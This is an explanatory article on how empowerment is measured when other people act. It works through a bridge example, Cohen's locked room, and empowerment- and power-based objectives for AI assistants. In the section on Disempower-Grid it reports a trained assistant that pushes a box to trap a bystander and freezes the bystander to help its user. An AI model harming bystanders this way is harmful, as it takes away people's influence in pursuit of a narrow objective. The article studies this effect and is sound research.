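# What other people are assumed to do when one person's empowerment is computed

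## Empowerment and the question of what other people do

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. The idea comes from research on artificial life and robotics. *Empowerment*, a 2005 conference paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire, proposed it as a common measure for things that otherwise look unrelated, namely the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a bank account. Each of these gives its owner more options, and empowerment measures those options without needing a list of the owner's aims. Others have since applied it to people, for instance as a target for machines that assist them, or as a check on whether such machines reduce bystanders' influence.

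Most work on empowerment has studied one agent alone in its world, as Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. When two people act in the same place, each person's empowerment depends on what the other does, so computing it requires an assumption about the other's behavior.

### Actions as signals

The number of actions open to someone is a poor measure of their influence. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, the companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of an agent with a hundred possible actions that all lead to the same perceived result. That agent has no control over anything, and an agent with only two actions has more influence if it can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable results. Influence should therefore be measured by how much the result depends on the action, and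 information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for communication lines, already had a quantity for this.

In Shannon's model of communication, a sender puts a signal into a channel and a receiver gets a possibly different signal out. The channel is a table that gives the probability of each received signal for each signal sent. Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent's situation in the same way, with the action A as the signal sent and the later state S as the signal received. Everything that turns actions into consequences goes into the table p(s | a), the probability of state s after action a.

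Suppose for a moment that we also know how often the person takes each action. Then we can compute the mutual information between action and state, which is the amount that somebody who sees the state learns, on average, about the action:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H stands for entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it, and is given by H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The second term, H(S | A), is the uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known. The bigger the drop from H(S) to H(S | A), the more the state depends on the action.

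Mutual information has a drawback as a measure of potential influence. A person who does the same thing every day scores zero, however strongly the world would respond if they did something else. Klyubin and colleagues therefore take the largest value over all the ways of spreading probability across the actions:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Shannon called this maximum channel capacity, so empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to the later state. If the person acts several times before the state is read, A stands for the whole sequence of actions. The probing distribution, the spread of actions used in the test, is hypothetical. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in their survey *Empowerment* that the spread that reaches the maximum differs from how an agent pursuing empowerment then behaves. Some later authors skip the maximisation, compute the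 information for a person's actual behaviour, and call the result effective empowerment.

A light switch has two positions, and its lamp is either on or off. If the switch works and a coin toss decides its position, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp, and knowing the position removes all of it, so the capacity is 1 bit. If the wire is cut, the capacity is 0. If the wiring is faulty and the lamp ends up in the wrong state one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after we learn the position, so the capacity is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Somebody who always leaves this faulty switch up has a mutual information of 0 but an empowerment of 0.53 bits.

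When every action has exactly one result, knowing the action leaves no doubt about the state, so H(S | A) = 0 and the mutual information is just H(S). Entropy over k possible states is largest, at log₂ k, when all k are equally likely. The person can make them so by picking one action for each state and choosing among those actions with equal probability. A person who can bring about k distinguishable outcomes with certainty therefore has log₂ k bits of empowerment, which is 1 bit for two outcomes and 2 bits for four. On an open grid, an agent that can step to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put can reach 5 cells in one move and 13 in two, so Klyubin and colleagues calculate its empowerment as log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits for one move and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits for two.

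The table p(s | a) must also hold for actions that the person picks freely, whatever usually prompts them, because capacity assumes a sender with complete control over the signal. Mutual information is symmetric between its two variables, so it cannot be used to distinguish a cause from a correlate. A barometer reading carries information about tomorrow's storm, but moving the needle doesn't cause a storm. The condition causes no problems for light switches but becomes awkward when other people are around, since people take their cues from each other.

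### Which part of the future counts

The sensor, as the term is used here, is the part of the later state that counts as the person's outcome. This follows Shah and colleagues, who treat the sensor as a choice of which components of the future state an agent seeks to control. Klyubin and colleagues use the term more narrowly and tie it to what the agent itself perceives. They give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if the sensor covers only which page ends up open, but different results if it includes the reader's feeling of the hand moving.

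The choice of sensor can change an agent's empowerment considerably. In one of Klyubin and colleagues' experiments, an agent makes five moves on a grid that contains a box it can push. If the agent senses only its own position, its empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits wherever it starts, the same as if there were no box. If it also senses the box's position, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, although its abilities are the same.

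A sensor can also take in too much. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses every action it has ever taken. Each action sequence then counts as a different outcome, so the agent's empowerment is at the maximum everywhere and can't be used to tell good positions from bad ones.

### A table with a missing entry

The 2005 model consists of the agent's sensor, the agent's actions, and R, "the rest of the system". In a maze, nothing in R makes choices, so the maze alone determines the channel p(s | a). If R contains another person, though, the world determines only what follows from a pair of actions, one from each person. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, write the rule of their world this way, in terms of a human's action and a robot's action. They obtain a channel for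 the human only after they specify how the robot behaves, because until then there is no p(s | a) whose capacity could be computed.

Early work on empowerment already left open what other agents do. Klyubin and colleagues remark that a predator in the maze would change an agent's empowerment. They suggest modeling this by giving all actions the same effect once the predator has eaten the agent, which reduces its empowerment to zero. This covers what happens after the agent is caught, but they give no rule for where the predator moves, and the chance of being caught depends on that.

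Later papers make different assumptions about what other people do. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained a simulated assistant to raise one user's effective empowerment. They found that a bystander lost influence, relative to a reference assistant, in 27 to 96 per cent of their generated grid worlds, depending on the conditions. They held the user's and the bystander's behaviour fixed, and they acknowledge that the bystander does not learn to respond to the assistant. Shah and colleagues instead let every agent's test actions disturb every other agent's channel at once. Salge and colleagues report from earlier studies that the empowerment of agents in a shared environment "becomes intertwined", so that in some settings one agent can gain only at the other's expense, while in others selfish maximisation leaves everyone with high empowerment.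 A figure for one person's empowerment among other people therefore means little without a statement of what those people were assumed to do.

### The bridge

A small example is enough to compare the assumptions. Ana and Ben stand at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge. Each has two actions, go and wait. A person crosses only if they go while the other waits. If both go, they meet in the middle and back out, so both end up where they started, as they do if both wait.

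| Ana | Ben | Ana's own outcome | Ben's own outcome | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | go | not across | not across | nobody across |
| go | wait | across | not across | Ana across |
| wait | go | not across | across | Ben across |
| wait | wait | not across | not across | nobody across |

The two sensors correspond to different columns. Ana's own-outcome sensor registers only whether she is across, so it has two possible readings. The full-state sensor registers where both people end up, and it has three possible readings, because a failed attempt by both looks the same afterwards as no attempt. The full state does not include their choices. If it did, it would always distinguish Ana's two actions, and her score would be as uninformative as that of Salge and colleagues' agent with perfect memory.

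When s is Ana's own outcome, the rules of the bridge aren't enough to fill in her table p(s | a). If she waits, she stays where she is with probability 1. If she goes, she gets across with a probability equal to the probability that Ben waits, which the rules don't specify. They also don't specify whether Ben sees what Ana does before he chooses, so that must be assumed too. The full-state sensor has the same problem, and with it the outcome when Ana waits also depends on Ben, because he can cross only if she waits.

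Records of past crossings may not supply the missing probability. Suppose Ana has always been careful and has set off only after seeing Ben stop. The records will show that she gets across nearly every time she goes, but not how often she would get across if she went whether or not Ben had stopped. The capacity formula requires that second probability because it treats her action as freely chosen.

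### Information and goals

A second family of measures of influence starts from goals instead of capacity. The analyst lists many goals that a person might have, estimates how well the person could attain each one if they pursued it, and combines the estimates into one number. On the scale that Heitzig and Potham (2026) use in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, k goals that a person can attain for sure give log₂ k bits, the same as k sure outcomes give under empowerment. In other cases the two measures can disagree. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a world in which a human has three moves and one of four possible goals, and a robot decides which controls respond. If the robot frees a board of seven toggles and blocks the way to the goals, the human has 9 bits of empowerment and no chance of attaining any goal. If it freezes the toggles and opens the way, empowerment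 falls to 3.70 bits and the human can attain whichever goal they hold. They designed this case to make the measures disagree, but in 1,000 randomly generated environments empowerment and a score that rises with goal-based power mostly went up and down together, with a rank correlation of about 0.58. Goal-based measures still depend on what other people do. If Ana's goal is to be on the other side of the bridge, her chance of attaining it depends on whether Ben waits.

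### Three assumptions about Ben

The options in use come down to the following.

- Under the fixed-policy assumption, Ben follows a given policy (a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation), and this policy stays the same whoever Ana is and however the analyst tests her influence.
- Under the worst-case assumption, Ben acts so as to make Ana's figure as small as possible.
- Under the best-response assumption, Ben chooses what serves his own aims, given what Ana does or what he expects her to do.

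Ana has two actions, so her empowerment cannot exceed log₂ 2 = 1 bit under any assumption. With the same bridge and the same rules, it can take almost any value between 0 and 1 bit, depending on what the analyst assumes about Ben and which sensor the analyst picks.

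## Holding other people to a fixed policy

The simplest way to fill the gap in Ana's table is to choose one policy for Ben and keep it fixed throughout the calculation. Ben then becomes part of Ana's surroundings, like a gate that opens with a known probability, and the analyst computes her empowerment as though she were alone.

### Averaging the other person out

The rules of the world supply P(s′ | s, a, b), the probability of the next state s′ when the current state is s, Ana does a and Ben does b. Ben's policy supplies π(b | s), the probability that he does b in state s. Multiplying the two and adding up over Ben's actions leaves a table that contains only Ana's action:

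p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this formula with a robot in Ben's place. Ana's empowerment is the capacity of the resulting table. Because it depends on π, their symbol for the human's empowerment includes the robot's policy.

The method needs a model of everyone except the person it measures, because capacity does not depend on that person's own habits and aims. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used this to design an assistant that moves heavy blocks out of a simulated person's way. The assistant knew neither the person's goal nor their policy, and assumed only that the person could step into any free neighbouring cell. It estimated the person's empowerment as the logarithm of the number of distinct end states in 1,000 sampled trajectories. When blocks surrounded the person at the centre of the grid, this assistant got them to their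 goal in every trial, while an assistant that tried to infer the goal, with every cell as a candidate, succeeded in half. When goal inference had only two candidates and one was right, it always succeeded and took 2.57 steps on average, against 4.8 for the empowerment assistant. These grids contained only one person. With a second person present, the assistant would also have had to assume something about how that person moves.

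### Ana's figures on the bridge

Let p be the probability that Ben goes, and start with the own-outcome sensor. If Ana waits, she is certainly not across. If she goes, she gets across with probability 1 − p. Let q be the probability of going in the probing distribution, so that she gets across with probability y = q(1 − p). Write h(x) for the entropy of an event that has probability x. When Ana waits, nothing about her outcome is uncertain. When she goes, the uncertainty is that of Ben's choice, h(p). The mutual information is therefore

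I = h(y) − q · h(p) = h(y) − y · h(p)/(1 − p)

To find the maximum, we set the derivative with respect to y to zero, which gives log₂((1 − y)/y) = h(p)/(1 − p). Putting this back into the formula for I gives

capacity = log₂(1 + 2^(−h(p)/(1−p))) = log₂(1 + (1 − p) · p^(p/(1−p)))

If Ben tosses a fair coin, h(p) is 1, the exponent is −2, and the capacity is log₂(1 + ¼) ≈ 0.32 bits. The maximum is at y = 0.2, which means q = 0.4, so Ana goes slightly less often than she waits. This is because only going has an uncertain result.

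The same calculation for other values of p, and for the full-state sensor, gives these figures in bits:

| Probability that Ben goes | Own-outcome sensor | Full-state sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ana's empowerment falls steadily as Ben goes more often if the sensor is her own outcome, but falls and then recovers if the sensor is the full state. At p = 1 Ana can never cross, but her full-state empowerment is still 1 bit because her choice determines whether Ben crosses. Her power to block him therefore counts for as much as her power to cross at p = 0.

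The dip in the middle reflects a general property of mutual information. For any fixed probing distribution, it is a convex function of the channel, so the average of two channels carries at most the average of what each carries separately. Ana's table at p = 0.5 is the even average of her tables at p = 0 and p = 1. Those carry 1 bit each, so their average can carry at most 1 bit, and here it carries half a bit. When Ben always waits, "nobody across" shows that Ana waited too, and when he always goes, it shows that she went. When he tosses a coin, "nobody across" comes up half the time and could mean either. The other half of the time somebody is across, which identifies Ana's action. An observer who also knew what Ben had done could always work out Ana's action, so the missing half bit is lost by averaging over what Ben does.

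### Potential and actual influence

Effective empowerment uses the same averaged table but takes Ana's actual behaviour instead of maximising over her possible behaviours. Suppose Ben tosses a coin and only Ana's own outcome counts. If Ana also tosses a coin, her effective empowerment is h(0.25) − 0.5 ≈ 0.31 bits, just below the capacity. If she goes nine times out of ten, it is h(0.45) − 0.9 ≈ 0.09 bits. If she always goes or never goes, it is 0.

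A fixed policy is still used partly because it is easier to compute with. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) note in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that the original definition requires optimising over whole sequences of actions, which is hard in large worlds or over long periods. The drawback is that the resulting figure mixes a person's opportunities with how variable their behaviour is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this for someone who pursues a goal. If the goal is known, a person who always picks the same best action generates no information, so the information comes from the observer not knowing which goal the person has.

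The difference was measured in 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes. The simulated human's goal was one of the five outcomes, chosen with equal probability, and the human took the action most likely to bring it about. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits and effective empowerment 0.497 bits, or 85 per cent of capacity. Effective empowerment came this close only because the goals varied. A person with one fixed goal in the same situations would have had zero effective empowerment.

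### Several moves in a row

In the original definition a person commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance, and the sensor reads the state at the end. Researchers call this the open-loop form. People usually watch what happens and adjust, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop form:

empowerment = max Σ_t I(A₁ … A_t ; S_t | S₀ … S_{t−1})

The maximum runs over all rules that let each action depend on everything that has happened so far. Each term of the sum measures how much the actions up to time t reveal about the new state beyond what the earlier states already showed. The sum is called directed information because it counts the influence of actions on states but not of states on later actions. Without that restriction, someone who only reacts to events would get credit for causing them. A fixed sequence of actions is one of the permitted rules, so closed-loop empowerment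 is never lower than open-loop empowerment.

Suppose Ana and Ben meet at the bridge on two days, starting from opposite ends each morning, and Ben tosses a coin each day. Each day is a separate use of the same channel, so Ana's empowerment over her own two outcomes is 2 × 0.32 = 0.64 bits. If the sensor records only the second day's outcome, her empowerment is 0.32 bits.

The formula averages only over the part of Ben's behaviour that the state doesn't determine. Suppose a lamp at his end of the bridge lights up beforehand on the days he is going to go, which is half of all days. If the analyst includes the lamp in the state, Ana has 1 bit of empowerment when the lamp is off and none when it is on, which averages 0.5 bits. If the analyst leaves the lamp out, the formula again treats Ben's choice as a coin toss and her figure drops to 0.32 bits, even though the bridge and both people's behaviour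 are the same.

### Fixed rules that react

Under a fixed policy, Ben's actions can still vary depending on what Ana did earlier, but the rule he follows must stay the same while the analyst tests her.

In this version of the two-day example, Ana's sensor is her own outcome on day two. A stubborn Ben goes on both days, so she never gets across and has 0 bits of empowerment. A reciprocating Ben goes on day one, then waits on day two if Ana let him cross on day one, and otherwise goes. With this Ben, Ana gets across on day two if she waits on day one and then goes, and every other sequence leaves her where she was. She can bring about either outcome with certainty, so she has 1 bit. Ben's policy can depend only on what the state contains, so for the formula to work, the state on day two must include the result of day one.

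Replacing Ben's reciprocation with how often he goes on average gives the wrong value for Ana's empowerment. If Ana tosses a coin to choose her first move, Ben goes on the second day half the time. Treating his choice as an independent coin toss gives 0.32 bits, but this ignores that Ana's first move determines what he does.

### Choosing the policy

The most common choices are to assume that other people do nothing, act at random, or behave as past data predict.

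Assuming that Ben does nothing requires no data, and on the bridge it gives Ana her full 1 bit because doing nothing there means waiting. If Ben were a gatekeeper and the gate stayed shut unless he opened it, the same assumption would leave Ana with 0 bits. Assuming that others are inactive can therefore give the highest or the lowest empowerment of any assumption about them, depending on what happens by default.

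If Ben acts uniformly at random, which looks more neutral, Ana's empowerment is 0.32 bits, but this figure depends on how finely the analyst divides up his actions. If his options are listed as walk, run, cycle and wait, and the first three all put him on the bridge, he goes with probability 0.75 and Ana's empowerment falls to 0.14 bits, even though nothing about the bridge has changed. Duplicates among Ana's own actions don't affect her empowerment, because the capacity maximisation can ignore them.

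Predicting other people's behaviour from data avoids having to choose their policy arbitrarily. If records show that Ben goes one time in ten, whatever Ana does, her empowerment is 0.76 bits. Pretrained language models can now make such predictions about complicated behaviour. Ellis and colleagues used one to estimate what a programmer will write next. Using samples of human-written code, they trained a coding assistant to write the longest continuation whose estimated probability stays above a threshold, and then stop. If the model gives successive words probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and 0.31, so with a threshold of 0.5 the assistant learns to stop after the third word. The reasoning is that predictable text carries little information about the future, so the programmer loses little influence by not typing it. In a study with 18 people,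 participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78 per cent of the time.

Their predictor models the person they are helping, so it replaces the maximisation over that person's own actions. The same technique could supply a policy for Ben, but the data would describe how he behaved under past conditions. Those conditions no longer hold if the analyst uses the resulting figure to redesign the bridge or to train a machine that works near it.

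### Cohen's locked room

Even a perfectly accurate prediction of what other people will do can miss a limit on the freedom of the group. *Does collective unfreedom matter?* examines at length an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Ten people are in a locked room with a single key. Whoever takes the key to the door can leave, but the door opens just far enough to let one person out and then shuts for good. Nobody leaves. Cohen holds that each of the ten is free to leave, but that they are collectively unfree, because each one's freedom depends on the other nine not using theirs.

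Suppose Ana is one of the ten and the sensor reads only whether she gets out. If the others stay put, she has 1 bit of empowerment, and the same calculation gives each of the others 1 bit. If the other nine all rush for the key and everyone who tries is equally likely to get it, Ana gets out with probability 0.1 when she tries. This is the same channel as in the bridge example when Ben goes nine times out of ten, so her empowerment is 0.05 bits.

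The article compares this room with a second one in which everybody can leave, one after another. In the second room, Ana has 1 bit whether the others stay or rush for the door. Assuming that the others stay put therefore gives her 1 bit in both rooms, although people in the second are better off. Nobody in the example does leave, so the assumption is true there, and the problem comes from what the others could do.

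How to interpret this result depends on one's view of freedom. On the standard liberal view, Ana can leave and nobody is stopping her, so 1 bit is the right answer. The article sides with republican theories of freedom, associated with Philip Pettit, on which a person is less free if somebody else has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. Ana has some protection because she could leave first, but that would lock nine people in for ever, and the article argues that control hardly counts if using it is so morally bad. Another reply, which the article calls the Compossibility Response, is that a freedom to leave counts only if one person's leaving doesn't take the same freedom from the others. On this view, Ana is free to leave the second room but not the first.

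The republican concern is about how much empowerment Ana would have under policies that the others could adopt but don't. A single fixed policy can't express that, so an analyst would have to compute her empowerment under a range of policies. Taking the lowest value in the range leads to the worst-case assumption. In the first room the lowest value is 0, since any one of the others could get to the key before her.

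### An assistant among people with fixed policies

Yang and colleagues' experiments on assistants and bystanders use fixed policies at several points. Their test bed, Disempower-Grid, is a family of small grid worlds with a user, a bystander, an assistant and boxes. Both humans follow a path-planning algorithm towards goals that an assistant trained on empowerment cannot see. They choose each move from what they currently observe rather than following a fixed route, but their planning rule stays the same while the assistant learns.

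They define harm to the bystander by comparison with a reference assistant. Let J_B(π) be the bystander's expected empowerment over an episode when the assistant follows policy π. The loss is

D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π)

and the assistant disempowers the bystander when D_B is above zero. The choice of reference therefore matters as much as the choice of policy for Ben did. An assistant can leave a bystander with plenty of influence and still count as harmful if the reference would have left them with more.

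A theorem in the paper links this loss to individual actions. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. If the trained assistant takes such actions η more times per episode than the reference does, and everything else it does offsets at most ε of the loss, then D_B is at least ηδ − ε. For example, three extra trade-offs at 0.4 bits each, with at most 0.5 bits offset elsewhere, mean a loss of at least 0.7 bits. The theorem mostly adds up losses and offsets, and the result depends heavily on the bound ε. But it describes the mechanism in the grids, where the typical trade-off is to close a bottleneck that the bystander needs.

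Yang and colleagues varied what the assistant could do:

- In one version the assistant moves around the grid and can push and pull adjacent boxes. It learned to push a box into a hallway, which freed the user and trapped the bystander. The user would have been helped just as much if the assistant had simply stepped aside.
- Taking away its ability to pull made it less useful to the user and about equally harmful to the bystander.
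- An assistant with no body, which could move any box from a distance, also disempowered the bystander.
- When this assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps, it learned to do so, although its only objective was the user's empowerment.

The bystander lost influence in 27 to 96 per cent of generated environments, depending largely on the assistant's objective and abilities and on the layout. In one set of 110 push-and-pull layouts that differed only in where the key and the goal were, the bystander lost influence in 106. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could no longer use the box to block it.

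These rates don't estimate the odds that an assistant harms bystanders in general. The procedure that generates random layouts deliberately starts the user where boxes can trap them, and Yang and colleagues say that the effect needs a bottleneck.

Besides the path planning, the figures involve a second assumption about other people, that they move at random. To estimate someone's empowerment, the algorithm tries each of that person's possible first moves many times while everybody else moves at random, then has everyone, including the person, move at random for the remaining steps. It records where the person ends up and computes the mutual information between the first move and that final position, with all first moves equally likely. In the actual episode, however, the humans walk purposefully to their goals. The estimate also treats the assistant's actions as random, even if it has learned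 to freeze the bystander whenever it can.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment, leaving aside what such a sum means. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant did harm, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and did not change it significantly in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly, which Yang and colleagues see as a drawback for an assistant meant to help that user.

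The two path planners that Yang and colleagues call "adaptive humans" react only to what they currently observe, so the bystander never learns to anticipate the assistant. A person who had seen the box coming a few times might leave the hallway earlier, and the measured loss would shrink. They might also start getting in the user's way, which would change the user's gain as well. The experiments can't show which would happen. The freezing result probably depends least on this simplification, because a frozen bystander can't respond until the four steps are over.

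## What the person believes others will do, and what they will do

Unlike the bystanders in Yang and colleagues' grids, people usually predict what others will do, and they can be wrong. Suppose Ben always waits at the bridge, but Ana is convinced he will go, so she never sets off. Her mistaken belief changes what she does, but her empowerment is still 1 bit because capacity doesn't depend on how she actually behaves.

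A measure based on how a person would actually behave can include that person's beliefs. It then contains two assumptions about what other people will do, one that the person uses to plan and one that the evaluator uses to score the result. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, built a goal-based measure of this form, a forerunner of their 2026 one. They meant it as the objective of a robot, so the robot is the evaluator here. "Robot" is their word for any AI system that acts among people. The robot doesn't know anyone's goals, but it has a list of goals that each person might have and a model of how a person with each of those goals would decide.

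### From beliefs to a score

A goal in this measure is an event, such as Ana being across at the end. The list of goals must be broad enough that every course of events fulfils at least one of them. For each goal, the robot first computes how good each action looks to the person. Write a for the person's action, b for what the other people do, r for the robot's action and g for the goal. For a single decision, the chance of success that the person plans with is

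Q(a, g) = Σ_b μ(b) · min_r P(g | a, b, r)

The belief μ is the probability that the person gives to each combination of other people's actions. It can differ between situations and reflects social norms, but nothing in the calculation adjusts it to what the others really do. The person is cautious about the robot and assumes it will take the worst action that it hasn't bindingly promised to avoid. Since the minimum is inside the sum, the imagined robot picks the most harmful reply to each goal and each combination of human actions, which a real robot that doesn't know the goal could not do.

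The person then acts on these chances, though imperfectly:

π(a | g) = ν · π⁰(a | g) + (1 − ν) · e^(β·Q(a, g)) / Σ_a′ e^(β·Q(a′, g))

With probability ν, the person follows a habit, π⁰. Otherwise they choose by softmax, which makes an action more likely the better it looks. When β = 0, all actions are equally likely, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the best-looking one. Heitzig and Potham suggest values of β between about 3 and 7 for people who err between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the time.

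Once the robot has this policy, μ and the minimum have done their work. The robot now computes the chance that the person would really attain the goal, using its own model of everybody:

V(g) = Σ_{a,b,r} π(a | g) · π_others(b) · π_robot(r) · P(g | a, b, r)

Here π_robot is the policy the robot will actually follow. The robot works out the other people's policies the same way as this person's, averaging over all the goals they might have because it doesn't know their goals either. Over several steps, the chances at the next state replace P, with a small discount for delay.

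Finally, the robot combines the chances for all the goals:

power = log₂ Σ_g V(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1 so that reliability counts. If one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses with four different possible outcomes in all, both have 1 bit when ζ = 1. When ζ = 2, the first person still has 1 bit, but the second has log₂(4 · ¼) = 0 bits.

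Because the score depends on what the person would do, their mistakes lower it. If each of k options is certain to fulfil a different goal, empowerment keeps growing as log₂ k. But power under this measure peaks at k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), about 19 options for β = 3 and ζ = 2, because with more options the person makes too many wrong choices.

### Ana's mistake

Ana and Ben are both human, so the minimum over robot actions has no effect in the bridge example. Ana's two possible goals are to end up across the bridge and to end up not across it. We set ζ = 2, leave out habits, and assume Ana is fully rational, so she picks the action that looks best to her, or picks at random if both look equally good. Ben in fact waits.

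If Ana expects him to wait, she is certain that going will take her across and that waiting will keep her where she is. She goes if she wants to be across and waits if she doesn't. Both plans work, so V is 1 for each goal and her power is log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit.

If she is sure that Ben will go, she expects to stay on her side whatever she does. Neither action then looks better to her for either goal, so she picks at random and gets across half the time. V is therefore 0.5 for each goal, and her power is log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit.

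The same steps give her figures, in bits, for other ways in which Ben might behave:

| | Ben always waits | Ben tosses a coin | Ben always goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana expects him to wait | 1 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Ana is sure he will go | −1 | −0.68 | 0 |

The upper row happens to match her empowerment over her own outcome at these three points, but not elsewhere. If Ben goes one time in ten, her power is log₂(1 + 0.9²) = 0.86 bits and her empowerment is 0.76 bits.

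The negative scores come from the exponent ζ. A person whose outcome is settled in advance attains one goal for certain and scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A person whose outcome is a coin toss, whatever they want, attains each of two goals half the time and scores −1 bit. Ana therefore scores lower if she is needlessly afraid of Ben than if he really does block her, although she only ever gets across in the first case. With ζ = 1, she would score 0 in both cases. Whether this ranking makes sense depends on how much one values reliability for its own sake, and someone who only ever wants to cross would surely reverse it.

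The drop from 1 to −1 also depends on Ana being completely certain. Let w be the probability that she gives to Ben's waiting. For both goals, the right action looks better than the wrong one by exactly w, so she picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βw)). If Ben in fact always waits, her power is

1 − 2 · log₂(1 + e^(−βw))

With β = 5, this gives 0.98 bits if Ana is sure that he will wait, 0.77 if she thinks there is a 50% chance, −0.37 if she thinks there is a 10% chance, and −1 if she is sure that he won't. A fully rational Ana would have 1 bit at any w above zero, because even a small chance that he will wait makes going her better option for getting across.

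In these examples we stipulated what Ben does. The robot could instead derive it from his two possible goals, being across or not being across. If Ben is fully rational and expects Ana to wait, he goes when he wants to be across and waits when he doesn't. Averaging over his goals then makes him equally likely to go or wait, and if Ana expects him to wait, her empowerment is 0.32 bits.

### Why beliefs need not be correct

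If the evaluator required everyone's beliefs to be correct, there would be no gap between what people expect others to do and what others actually do. People who choose well based on correct beliefs about each other are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Heitzig and Potham don't assume an equilibrium, because people are often wrong about each other. Assuming one would also complicate the computation, since a situation can have several equilibria, and an algorithm that learns everyone's policies at once has to learn each policy while the others are still changing. With fixed beliefs, the robot can work out each person's policy separately, before it chooses its own policy.

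Even when the person's beliefs about others are fixed, there can be more than one solution. In worlds where people can return to an earlier state, the value of an action depends on how well the person will choose later, which depends on how valuable they take those later choices to be. Heitzig and Potham give an example with one person and two states in which several policies are each self-consistent. At one setting of β, the person takes the better action about 52, 59 or 72 per cent of the time, depending on the solution. In the 52 per cent solution, they expect little more from the better action than from the other, so they choose it only slightly more often, which keeps its value low.

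The beliefs used in the calculation are also the robot's estimate of what Ana believes. If she is afraid of Ben but the robot models her as trusting him, it computes 1 bit for her when the correct value is −1. Heitzig and Potham warn that faulty training could leave a robot with a convenient but inaccurate picture of people's beliefs and habits, which they compare to wishful thinking.

### Promises

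Heitzig and Potham included the cautious assumption about the robot to give the robot a reason to make and keep promises, not for realism. In their example, a person wants the robot to do either task A or task B, and there are two buttons. The robot can promise that button 1 means A and button 2 means B. It can also do one of the tasks, or let the person press a button without saying what the buttons do.

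Without a promise, either button could lead to either task. The worst case for each button is the wrong task, so the person presses at random. Even if the robot secretly plans to respond to the buttons sensibly, each goal succeeds half the time, and with ζ = 2 the person has −1 bit. If the robot does A without asking, the person has 0 bits. After a promise, a fully rational person gets whichever task they want and has 1 bit. A person who presses the intended button with probability p has 1 + 2 · log₂ p bits, so promising gives them more bits than doing A when p is above about 0.71.

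Suppose a delivery robot takes Ben's place on the bridge and always waits, but hasn't promised to. If Ana wants to cross, the worst case is that the robot goes. She then expects to fail whether she goes or waits, so she picks at random. If she wants to stay, the worst case is that the robot waits, because going would then take her across, so she stays put. Her power is log₂(0.25 + 1) = 0.32 bits. If the robot promises to wait, her power rises to 1 bit, even though the robot behaves as before.

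A promise removes some of the robot's options, and the worst of those that remain can't be worse than the worst before. Every promise therefore raises the chance of success the person plans on for each action, or leaves it unchanged, whatever their goal. This doesn't guarantee that the person attains more. Suppose a promise lifts the worst case for route A from 0 to 0.5 and for route B from 0.2 to 0.3. The person switches from B to A, which is a loss if the robot was going to act so that B would certainly succeed and A would succeed only half the time. The robot has to choose promises that lead the person to choose well, which requires an accurate model of how they choose.

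### The 2026 version

In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham no longer build the person's reasoning into the measure. They take as given the robot's model of human behaviour, which assigns a probability to each action for each state and goal. The model may include beliefs, habits and mistakes, or it may simply be fitted to data. In the model, people can adapt to what the robot has done so far, but not to its policy, which they can't observe.

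Given such a model, how should the robot assess a person's capability to attain a goal? Heitzig and Potham lay down six axioms:

- C1: Capability depends only on how probable each course of events is, given the robot's policy, this person's policy for the goal, and other people's policies averaged over their possible goals.
- C2: It is zero exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal.
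- C3: It is 1 if the goal already holds, and otherwise below 1, because goals can lose their relevance with time.
- C4: Before that, it depends only on the probabilities of the capabilities that the person might have at the next step.
- C5: This dependence is continuous, and better prospects always mean a higher capability.
- C6: If two situations lead to some next state with the same probability, the capability at that state has no influence on which situation ranks higher.

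C6 is the independence condition from the theory of choice under risk. It requires the formula to average transformed capabilities and then apply a second function to that average. The axioms leave both functions largely open. Heitzig and Potham pick the simplest candidates and call the choice pragmatic. Capability then becomes the probability of reaching the goal, with a discount factor for each step it takes.

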